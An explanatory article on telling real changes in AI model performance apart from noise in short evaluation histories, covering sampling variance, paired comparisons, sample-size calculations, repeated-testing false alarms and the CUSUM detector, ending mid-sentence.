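# Detecting real shifts in AI model behaviour from short, noisy evaluation histories

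## What an evaluation history is and what can change in it

An evaluation history is a dated series of test scores or event counts for one AI model, or for successive models. Companies, researchers and users keep these histories to find out whether a system has become better or worse. Most are short, and their numbers vary even when the system stays the same. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) treats monitoring language models after release as a case of statistical process control, which factories use to monitor production lines, and asks, "Has the system's behavior changed?"

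Suppose an AI coding assistant solves 28 of 50 test tasks on Monday and 24 of 50 on Tuesday, so its score drops eight points, from 56% to 48%. If each task is an independent draw with the same chance p of success, the standard error of a score on n tasks (the typical distance between the score and the true rate) is √(p(1−p)/n), or about 7 points for each day. The standard error of the difference between the two days is √(7² + 7²), or about 10 points, which is larger than the drop. An assistant with a steady true rate of 52% would show a gap of four or more tasks, in either direction, on about 48% of such pairs of days.

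Ten points is somewhat too high if the tester uses the same 50 tasks each day, because some tasks come out the same way every time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the remaining variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran three models in two harnesses (a harness is the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and limits) on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults with automated tests. They ran each combination of model, harness and sampling setting ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Although nothing changed between runs, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. A common standard deviation was 1.5 points. With 50 tasks instead of 500, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points for one day's score and 6.7 for the difference between two days, so a drop of eight points would still be unremarkable.

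### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The formula pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T) turns these scores into probabilities, where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even. A program called the decoder then usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities.

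In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate how temperature affects an invented customer-support agent's choice between four next moves. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order (score 2.5) with probability 63.7%, escalates the case (1.35) with 20.2%, asks a clarifying question (1.0) with 14.2% and denies the request (−1.0) with 1.9%. The same message from the same customer therefore leads to something other than a look-up more than one time in three. The probability of a look-up rises to 86.9% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45.3% at 2.

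A model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already chosen, so a small early difference can lead an agent to open a different file and then make a different repair. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports sending one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company traced the cause to server load. A server handles many people's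 requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, the sum depends slightly on that order. With software that fixes the order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The effect appears in test scores. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares two runs of one coding model at temperature zero, which differed only in what would happen after a failed first attempt. On the first attempt, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other.

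We can therefore define a system's behaviour as a probability distribution over its possible outputs for each prompt. On a test task with a clear pass or fail, the distribution reduces to a single number, the probability of passing. For some tasks, this number is close to 0 or 1. In *AgentLens* (2026), one coding agent attempted 32 test points five times each. It passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. A benchmark score estimates the average probability of passing across the tasks. A shift is a change in the probabilities, and noise is the variation in a measured score that would occur even if they stayed the same.

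A model's outputs can vary from one run to the next even when its underlying behaviour hasn't changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper treats this as a sign of silent changes to the infrastructure, but one pass and one failure cannot support that reading. An unchanged model that passes the encoding test nine times in ten will pass and then fail on 9% of pairs of days, and one that passes half the time will do so on 25%. The study also tried several models on several prompts, which gave such a flip more than one chance to appear.

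### Three kinds of history

Many histories follow one named model through repeated tests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an unusually dense history, with hourly queries to 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers sell access to models) for more than four months. This was affordable because each query asked for only a single token and its probability. Tests that ask a model to complete a whole piece of work cost far more. The newsletter Latent Space put the price of one run of the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks into one score, at $2,088 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its highest effort setting. A daily run at that price would cost over $760,000 a year. Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 attempts used about 426,000 tokens each. People who want a daily figure therefore use fewer tasks or repeat them fewer times, which makes the results noisier.

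A history can also place successive models on one scale. OpenAI has reported that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. It had recommended this benchmark after concluding that SWE-bench Verified no longer gave a meaningful signal. Such a series has only one point per release, so spending more on runs makes each point more precise but cannot add points. The points must also come from comparable conditions, so the Center for AI Safety tests all models in the same setup in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

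Some histories count incidents in use, such as deleted files or unauthorised actions. Because these events are rare, there may be few to count even when use is enormous. Latent Space, summarising an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, reported that 0.8% of agents' tool calls (actions such as running a command or sending a message) appeared irreversible. Irreversible actions are usually legitimate, so harmful ones must be much rarer. If a type of incident occurs four times a month on average, it is normal to see two in one month and six in another.

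### Four explanations for any movement

When a number in one of these histories goes up or down, there are four possible explanations, and several may be at work together:

- chance
- a changed measurement
- a changed system
- a changed mix of tasks or users

Besides varying by chance, as the Monday and Tuesday scores did, scores can change because the test conditions have changed. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the configuration of the test machines can shift coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes by more than the gap between the leading models. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, the difference between the setups with the most and least resources reached six points, according to an unofficial summary of the paper. Benchmarks also change between versions. For version 4.0, the maintainers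 of Terminal-Bench recalibrated time, processor and memory limits, repaired tasks and removed those that had become too easy. These changes improved the benchmark, but testers cannot treat a score on 4.0 as a continuation of scores on 3.0 without testing an old model under the new conditions.

When most people complain that a model has got worse, they mean that the system has changed. The provider may have trained the model further, compressed it to save computation or rewritten its standing instructions. Xie adds that the change may also be in the retrieval system, the tools or the policy on refusals. A company that alters the harness in its coding product changes the system its customers use, even if the model inside is the same, but a researcher who alters the harness of a test changes the measurement. So whoever keeps an evaluation history has to define at the start what counts as the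 system.

A change in the mix of tasks or users can change a measurement even if the model's probability of each outcome on a given task stays the same. Suppose an assistant solves 80% of easy requests and 30% of hard ones. If half the requests are hard, it succeeds on 55% of them overall. If the hard share rises to 60%, it succeeds on 50%, and the five-point fall comes entirely from the change in what users ask for. A similar change may explain some data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic offered two possible reasons, which it called hypotheses: the number of users had doubled between January and mid-February, bringing in a wider variety of sessions, and people had returned from their holidays to different work.

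Using the same test tasks in every run protects an evaluation history from changes in the mix of tasks. Counts from real use don't have this protection, and a tracker that draws new tasks every day is only partly protected.

### The vocabulary of testing

Statisticians begin with the null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing has changed. In the Monday and Tuesday case, this means the two true success rates are equal. For model monitoring, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines the null hypothesis as the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, being the same before and after. This is narrower than a hypothesis about behaviour, because a provider can change the model's answers by rewriting its standing instructions, without changing any parameters.

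The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For a gap of four tasks it is 0.48, the 48% from the opening example. (The usual bell-curve approximation gives 0.42.) The p-value is easily confused with the probability that nothing changed, which also depends on how common real changes are. The two scores contain no information about that.

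A confidence interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The 95% interval here runs from a fall of 27.5 points to a rise of 11.5, and intervals built this way contain the true value 95% of the time. This interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it is also wide enough to include a fall of 25 points. A report of "no significant difference" between Monday and Tuesday therefore does not show that the assistant is stable.

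A false alarm is a declared change where none occurred. Many testers declare a change when the p-value is below 0.05, which limits false alarms to about 5% of comparisons where nothing changed. At one such comparison a day, a system that never changes would produce about 18 false alarms a year on average.

Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size when one has occurred. If the assistant's true rate fell from 56% to 48%, a comparison of two days with 50 tasks each would detect the fall about 13% of the time at the 0.05 threshold. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but reduce power further, so the way to raise power without adding false alarms is to collect more data. Halving the size of the change quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that a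 gain of two points on 500 tasks takes about nine runs to detect, and a gain of one point about 36. Those numbers fit a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power.

### Detection and attribution

Detection means showing that a change is larger than noise can plausibly explain, while attribution means showing which cause produced the change, and how much of it. A very small p-value achieves only detection, because it is evidence against chance but the change could still come from the measurement, the system, or the mix of tasks or users. The hourly monitoring in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. When the researchers asked about them, two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. The monitoring data show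 when the outputs changed, but an outsider would need the provider's records or an experiment that varies one condition at a time to identify the cause. Anthropic had such an experiment for its test machines, so it could measure how much they contributed, but for the shorter turns in Claude Code it had a plausible explanation without an experiment to test it.

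## Noise, signal and the smallest change that can be seen

Whether a test can detect a shift depends on the size of the shift relative to the noise in the scores. Part of that noise comes from the choice of questions, and part from the answers the model happens to give. Repeating the same questions reduces only the noise from the answers. Before running a test, a tester who knows how large each part is can work out the smallest change the test is likely to detect.

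### Noise from questions and noise from answers

Suppose a tester draws n questions at random from a large pool and collects K answers to each one. For each question, the model has some probability p of answering correctly. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, splits the squared standard error of the score into two parts:

squared standard error = (variance of p across questions + mean of p(1−p) / K) / n

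Question noise comes from the variance of p across questions. It is large when some questions are easy for the model and others are hard, because the score then depends on how many easy questions the tester happened to draw. Answer noise comes from the term p(1−p), the variance of a single pass-or-fail answer, which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when the model always passes or always fails. Averaging K answers per question divides the answer noise by K but doesn't change the question noise, whereas adding questions reduces both.

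Suppose the coding assistant that solved 28 of 50 tasks on Monday solves half the tasks in a large pool with probability 0.90 and the other half with probability 0.22, so its true success rate is 56%. Each probability p is 0.34 from the mean, so the variance of p across tasks is 0.34², or 0.1156. The mean of p(1−p) is (0.0900 + 0.1716)/2, or 0.1308. The two add up to 0.2464, which is 0.56 × 0.44, so with one answer per task the formula gives the same result as the simpler one for independent draws. Dividing 0.2464 by 50 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 7.0 points for one day's score.

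That figure applies if the tester draws 50 new tasks every day, since some days will then have more easy tasks than others. If the tester keeps one set of 25 easy and 25 hard tasks, only the answers vary from day to day, and the standard deviation is √(0.1308/50), or 5.1 points. Collecting more answers per task has very different effects in the two cases:

| Answers per task | Standard deviation with 50 new tasks each day | Standard deviation with the same 50 tasks |
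|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 points | 5.1 points |
| 4 | 5.4 points | 2.6 points |
| 16 | 5.0 points | 1.3 points |
| Unlimited | 4.8 points | 0 |

Fixing the tasks makes the scores steadier but narrows what they measure. Even if unlimited answers gave the tester the assistant's exact success rate on 50 randomly chosen tasks, that rate would still typically differ from its rate on the whole pool by 4.8 points. If the assistant gets worse at database work and none of the 50 tasks involves a database, the score won't change. A fall too large to be answer noise shows that something has changed, but the size of the fall applies only to those tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) argues that testers can ignore question noise only when they care about one specific set of questions, as with a driving test whose questions are public. A fixed set therefore works well for detecting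 a change, but less well for measuring how much worse the assistant has become at programming.

### What repeated answers can buy

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of noise on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site that grades solutions automatically. Each of 16 models tried each problem five times under each of two prompts, for 15,840 attempts in total. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little answer noise to remove. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for performance on new problems by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. In the invented example above, which has fewer all-or-nothing tasks, it would narrow the interval by nearly a third.

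In the same data, five attempts at each of 99 problems give 495 results. Putting n = 495 into the formula for independent draws produced an interval about half as wide as it should have been for performance on new problems, because repeated attempts at one problem provide less information about new problems than attempts at different ones. The same interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for performance on those 99 problems, because the formula counted lasting differences in difficulty as noise. With correct intervals for new problems, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

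These results come from a low temperature, 0.3, and higher temperatures usually produce more answer noise. Lowering the temperature is a poor way to remove this noise, as Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* with the example of a true-or-false test. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model's p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance of p is then 1/12 and the mean of p(1−p) is 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its more probable answer, so every p becomes 0 or 1, the answer noise disappears and the variance across questions rises to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 in both cases, but at temperature zero the tester can no longer reduce it by repeating questions. Changing the temperature also alters the behaviour under test.

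For questions with a one-word answer, Miller recommends reading the model's probability for the correct word instead of sampling answers. This eliminates the answer noise, which cuts the variance by two thirds in the true-or-false example. Agents that work through a long task have no single probability to read, so testers have to repeat the task.

Adding new questions usually helps more than repeating existing ones when the goal is to generalise, but writing and checking a question costs more than running a model once more. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the best number of answers per question is the square root of (answer noise × cost of a question) / (question noise × cost of an answer). On their benchmark, a second answer per question becomes worthwhile once a new question costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer.

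To use any of these formulas, a tester must estimate the answer noise, which takes at least two answers per question. If a model passes a share q of its K attempts at a question, q(1−q) × K/(K−1) is an unbiased estimate of p(1−p), and the tester averages this estimate over the questions. Many testers instead run the whole benchmark K times and take the standard deviation of the K scores. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five answers to each, the variance of that estimate was about 500 times that of the question-by-question estimate. An evaluation history should therefore include the result of every question as well as the daily total.

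### Comparing results question by question

When two models answer the same questions, a tester can compare their results on each question and average the differences. Statisticians call this a paired comparison. It reduces noise because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so its difficulty largely cancels out. For one answer per question, the variance of the difference is

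(variance of A's results + variance of B's results − 2 × covariance of their success probabilities) / n

and the covariance is larger the more the models agree about which questions are hard. If A and B are the same unchanged model on two different days, they agree perfectly. The question noise then cancels completely, leaving twice the mean of p(1−p), divided by n. For the assistant with 50 fixed tasks, the standard deviation of the difference between two days falls from 9.9 points to 7.2.

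Wang measured how much pairing helps, using stored results for individual questions from many benchmarks and comparing every pair of models, over 100,000 pairs in all. With one answer per question, the variance of a paired difference was usually close to p(1−p)/n, where p is the accuracy of one of the models, or about half the variance of an unpaired comparison. At the temperatures people normally use, between 0.7 and 1, most of the remaining variance was answer noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half the standard error from the answers.

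Pairing and repetition therefore work best together. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical pairs of models with about 50% accuracy:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
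| Paired, many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Two versions of a coding model started from the same point and went through different training. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a paired comparison with one answer per task gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five successive stages of training raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

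Wang's results need not contradict the finding that repetition narrows an interval by 23% at most, because the two studies estimated different quantities. Zhou and colleagues estimated how well one model would do on new problems, where question noise dominates. Wang estimated the difference between two models on shared questions, where most of the question noise cancels. Temperature also matters. In Wang's data for CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning, question noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and answer noise was larger at 0.8, though total noise was similar. Someone who tracks one model on fixed tasks is also comparing results on shared questions, so repetition is worthwhile.

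More precision also makes unimportant differences statistically significant. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions, each of which one model answers correctly 60% of the time and another 61%. With enough answers, this difference would be statistically significant. Yet if each model answered every question many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score 100%. A tester has to decide separately whether a difference is large enough to matter.

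### Counting the results that flip

For pass-or-fail results, an exact paired test needs only two counts. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts this test from a method Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The tester ignores questions with the same result both times and counts b, the number that went from pass to fail, and c, the number that went from fail to pass. If the model's accuracy is unchanged, a flip is equally likely to go either way, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

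Suppose that between Monday and Tuesday, nine of the 50 tasks went from pass to fail and five went from fail to pass, for a net loss of four. A fair coin tossed 14 times gives a split at least this uneven 42% of the time, so the p-value is 0.42. If only four tasks had changed, all from pass to fail, the p-value would be 0.125, which is still not significant.

When accuracy is unchanged, the variance of a paired difference is the proportion of questions that flip between right and wrong, divided by the number of questions. For a model with 50% accuracy and 10% flips, pairing reduces the variance to a fifth of its unpaired value. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon wanted to check whether methods for running models more cheaply make them worse. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 25,282 questions at temperature zero. When they repeated the run, 1.3% of results flipped, and up to 2.8%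 flipped when they changed the hardware or the serving software. Their test for degradation did not flag any of these harmless changes.

They detected a fall of 0.79 points after storing the model's working memory of the text at lower precision. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, so a fall this large was very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.00002). An unpaired comparison would have had a standard error of about 0.44 points, too large to settle whether the fall was real. The evidence is weaker for their main claim, that the method can detect a fall of 0.3 points. It comes from a fall of 0.29 points in a larger model, for which their three versions of the test gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. They declare a change if any of the three is below 0.05, which can raise the false alarm rate above 5%.

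Coding agents flip between passing and failing a task far more often. In the repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks was common, which implies that the result changes on about 22% of tasks between two runs of an unchanged system. Detecting a fall of 0.3 points with this much noise would take many more attempts.

Because only flips carry information, Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the small Llama model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and 5,604 questions had the same result every time. The remaining questions contained 89% of the flips when they stored the model's working memory at lower precision. Removing the stable questions saves nearly half the computation in a test for slight damage. There is still reason to keep some of the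 easy questions in a long-running tracker, because a serious fault could make the model fail tasks it had always passed.

### Questions that share a source

The formulas so far treat the questions as independent draws, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller used results from Anthropic's models to calculate standard errors with and without allowing for this grouping. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times as large as the one that ignored grouping. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

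When several questions come from the same source, the variance of the score is larger than for independent questions by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. Here m is the number of questions from each source, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between sources. It is 0 if results from the same source are no more alike than any others, and 1 if all questions from a source have the same result.

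Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked whether testers can predict the loss before they run a test. One of the two main benchmarks was GSM-Symbolic, which produces many versions of a school mathematics problem by changing the names and numbers in a template. Qiu gave a small mathematics model 100 problems at a time and varied only the number of templates behind them:

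| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points |

The correlation between problems from the same template, ρ, is about 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates give only about as much information as 13 independent ones. Going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation of the average score by only about 2%. With ten templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which assume independent problems, contained the true value only 51% of the time.

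Qiu estimated ρ from 15 of the original school problems and predicted the results on the others. The standard deviation should have been 2.8 times as large with ten templates as with 100, based on the design effect alone, but it was 3.5 times as large. This was because a draw of 100 templates used up much of the limited pool, so one draw closely resembled the next and the scores varied less than the formula implies. Accounting for the size of the pool raised the prediction to 3.49, against a measured 3.52. These figures are medians over 20 ways of dividing the data, and single predictions were wrong by up to 16%.

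The effect is much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks come from 12 software projects and ρ is typically about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from only two projects raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so those 40 tasks gave about the same precision as 26 drawn at random. Public results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict the increase for a typical new system to within about 3%, though ρ varied considerably between systems.

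A tracker that draws its tasks each day from a few projects will have noisier scores than one would expect from the number of tasks. A tracker that repeats the same tasks avoids this problem because its mix of projects stays the same, but if those tasks come from only two projects, its results may be a poor guide to performance on others.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the change divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For a drop of eight points between two days with 50 fixed tasks, the ratio is 8/7.2, or 1.1. With new tasks each day, it is 8/9.9, or 0.8. The ratio grows with the square root of the amount of data, so four times as many attempts double it. Kübler and colleagues show that, at a given false alarm rate, the power of their paired test depends only on this ratio.

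Developers of language models use a related ratio to choose benchmarks. Before training a large model, they often train small ones on different collections of text and pick the collection whose small model scores best. This works only if the benchmark ranks the small models in the same order as the large ones. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, define the two parts of the ratio as follows:

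- **Signal** is the gap between the highest and lowest final scores in a group of models trained with similar computing power, divided by the group's mean score.
- **Noise** is the standard deviation of one model's scores over the last few saved stages of its training, divided by their mean.

The team measured noise by how much a benchmark's scores varied between the last stages of training, because this requires no extra training. To check the measure, they trained ten models with different random starting values and ten with the training data in different orders. Benchmarks that were noisy by this measure also varied a lot between the models in each set (R² of 0.82 and 0.86).

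They then used models trained on 25 collections of text, with between 60 million and 1 billion parameters. For each benchmark, they calculated decision accuracy, the share of pairs of collections that the small models ranked in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with decision accuracy. The ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79, so it accounts for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because they chose the measure of spread with the highest correlation from more than 20 candidates.

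Changes to a benchmark that improved the signal-to-noise ratio generally improved decisions too. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, small models rarely reach the right answer, and the ratio was only 1.2. Models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the order of 46% of pairs of larger models, which is close to chance. Scoring models by the probability they gave to the correct solution raised the ratio to 7.0 and decision accuracy to 77%. Using fewer questions sometimes helped too. A selection of 16 subjects from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, had a higher ratio than the full test and a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher.

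Such a high ratio doesn't guarantee that a benchmark can detect a shift in a released model. The signal is the gap between the best and worst of 25 models, which may be much larger than the change a user worries about, and the noise comes from training, which is over by the time a model is in use. For an evaluation history, the tester has to use the smallest shift worth knowing about as the signal and the variation between repeated tests as the noise.

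### A change can be detectable before it stands out

Climate scientists distinguish detecting a change from its emergence, the point at which it exceeds one standard deviation of normal variability. Sceptics had cited a table in a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as evidence that scientists had not yet detected changes in most kinds of extreme weather. Rice (2025) replies in *Emergence vs Detection & Attribution* that the table shows which changes have emerged or will emerge, and that scientists can detect a trend, and attribute it to human influence, before it emerges.

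A change can be detectable without having emerged, because emergence compares the change with the variation of single observations, while detection compares it with the uncertainty of an average, which shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose the coding assistant, tested daily on the same 50 tasks, has its score fall permanently by 3.7 points. The fall is about 0.7 of the daily standard deviation of 5.1 points, so it has not emerged, and a typical score after the change would have been unremarkable before it. But the difference between two 30-day averages has a standard deviation of only 1.3 points, so comparing the 30 days before the change with the 30 days after would detect the fall about 80% of the time.

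A change can also be real before it is detectable. A fall of six points exceeds the daily standard deviation, but comparing one day before with one day after would detect it only about 13% of the time. Users may therefore be right that an assistant has become noticeably worse even when nobody has enough data to show it.

### How much data a test needs

Suppose a tester makes N attempts before a possible change and N after it, each on a newly drawn task, and the success rate is near p. The standard error of the difference between the two measured success rates is √(2p(1−p)/N).

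To limit false alarms to 5%, the tester declares a change only if the difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, in either direction. If the true change is δ, the measured difference varies around δ. It will exceed the threshold 80% of the time if δ is 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because a bell curve has 80% of its area above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The true change must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for N gives

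N = 2.80² × 2p(1−p) / δ²

For p = 0.56, this comes to about 3.87/δ², with δ as a fraction. If the tester uses the same tasks before and after, the mean of p(1−p) across the tasks replaces p(1−p). In the example with 25 easy and 25 hard tasks, that mean is 0.1308 instead of 0.2464, and the number of attempts falls by 47%:

| True change | Attempts before and after, new tasks | Attempts before and after, same 50 tasks | Days before and after, same 50 tasks once a day |
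|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 205 | 5 |
| 8 points | 600 | 320 | 7 |
| 4 points | 2,400 | 1,300 | 26 |
| 2 points | 9,700 | 5,100 | 103 |
| 1 point | 39,000 | 21,000 | 411 |

A daily tracker with 50 tasks can detect a fall of ten points within a week, but it would need more than a year of data both before and after the change to detect a fall of one point reliably. These figures assume a single comparison, planned in advance around a known date. Checking every day creates more opportunities for false alarms, and allowing for them requires more data.

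Pairing reduces the number of attempts needed by the share of the total variance that lies between questions. On the LeetCode problems that Zhou and colleagues used, this share was about 74% for the median model, so a test that repeats the same problems would need about a quarter of the attempts to detect a change of a given size. This calculation takes the size of the change in score as given. If the model passes most of the problems every time, a slight loss of ability may not affect the score at all.

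A long baseline also reduces the amount of new data needed. The table assumes equal amounts of data before and after the change, but the average of a very long baseline contains almost no noise, so the tester needs only half as many new attempts. With 50 fixed tasks a day, detecting a fall of four points would then take about 13 days of new data instead of 26.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference on SWE-bench Verified with 80% power requires nine runs per agent. Raising the power to 95% requires 15. Nine runs are 4,500 attempts, close to the 5,100 for fixed tasks in the table. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points in their data, so the same formula would give a range of about two to 13 runs for 80% power.

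For two different models, or for a tester who wants to generalise beyond the fixed questions, Miller gives a fuller version:

n = 2.80² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

Here n is the number of questions, ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two success probabilities, and σ² is each model's mean of p(1−p), divided by its number of answers per question. If a fault lowers the model's chance of success by the same amount on every question, ω² is zero. ω² is large when the fault severely affects a few kinds of question and leaves the rest unchanged, and the tester then needs many different questions to measure its overall effect.

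Miller uses the formula to argue that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. His example assumes no answer noise, success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both models, and a correlation of 0.5 between them. He gives ω² as 1/9, so detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. But his assumptions give ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, which reduces the number to about 727. He also calculates that with 198 questions and normal answer noise, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. With the corrected ω², it falls from 12.9 to 6.8. The correction slightly weakens the case for 1,000 questions, but the general advice still holds because many benchmarks have far fewer than 727.

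When p is close to zero, p(1−p) is small, so a change of a given number of percentage points takes fewer attempts to detect. But the changes that matter are also smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful response to 1% of test prompts and a new version that does so half as often. Detecting this improvement with 80% power takes about 4,670 prompts for each version. By the paper's calculation, two widely used sets of harmful requests, HarmBench (400 prompts) and AdvBench (520 prompts), would detect it only 19% and 23% of the time. According to the paper, a set too small for comparing two models may still be large enough to show that one model's rate of harm is below some limit. But with so few expected failures, the bell-curve approximation behind these formulas becomes unreliable, and testers need methods made for small counts.

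## Testing the same model again and again

Someone who tracks a model makes a new comparison every day, without knowing when or whether the model will change. With an ordinary significance test, this produces false alarms within weeks. Statisticians have developed other rules for continuous monitoring that keep false alarms rare but detect real changes with some delay.

### Thirty looks in a month

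Suppose the coding assistant's true success rate stays at 56%, and a tester compares each day's 50 runs with that rate at the 5% level. Each day has a 95% chance of passing without a false alarm. If the days are independent, the chance of 30 days without one is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. The tester therefore has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, and the average number of false alarms over that period is 1.5.

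The tester could instead test the total of all runs so far. Successive totals share most of their data, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly, to about 19% after ten looks and 32% after 50. But a tester who keeps looking will eventually see a "significant" change in a system that has not changed. Statisticians call this optional stopping, because the tester can choose to stop and report the result when it looks most striking.

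A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of looks. With 30 looks, a day's score must be 22 points from the baseline, instead of 14, to trigger an alarm. The chance of noticing an eight-point fall on any given day drops from 21% to 2%. The tester also has to choose the number of looks in advance, which is awkward for a tracker with no planned end.

Rules for continuous monitoring use a different measure of error. Xie defines the alarm time as the first moment when a statistic calculated from all the scores so far exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the detection delay, the time between a real change and the alarm. Testers therefore compare rules by how long they usually run before a false alarm and how quickly they detect a change of a given size.

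### Adding up small shortfalls

The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, in 1954. It adds up each day's shortfall from the baseline, so several slightly bad days can trigger an alarm even if none of them would do so alone. To detect a fall, the tester calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (μ₀ − xₜ) − k)

where Sₜ is the running total on day t, μ₀ the baseline and xₜ the day's score. The total starts at zero, and the tester declares a change when it reaches a threshold h. The allowance k is a small amount subtracted every day. It makes the total tend downwards when nothing has changed, and the floor at zero stops a run of good days from hiding a later fall. Testers usually set k to half the smallest shift they want to detect.

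With a baseline of 56%, an allowance of 2 points and a threshold of 28 points, one week might go as follows:

| Day | Score | Shortfall | Shortfall minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 56% | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 50% | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 46% | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 52% | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| 6 | 48% | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| 7 | 50% | 6 | 4 | 28 |

The alarm comes on day 7, although no score was more than ten points below the baseline. The last time the total was at zero, just before day 1, is an estimate of the changepoint.

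An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average time to an alarm:

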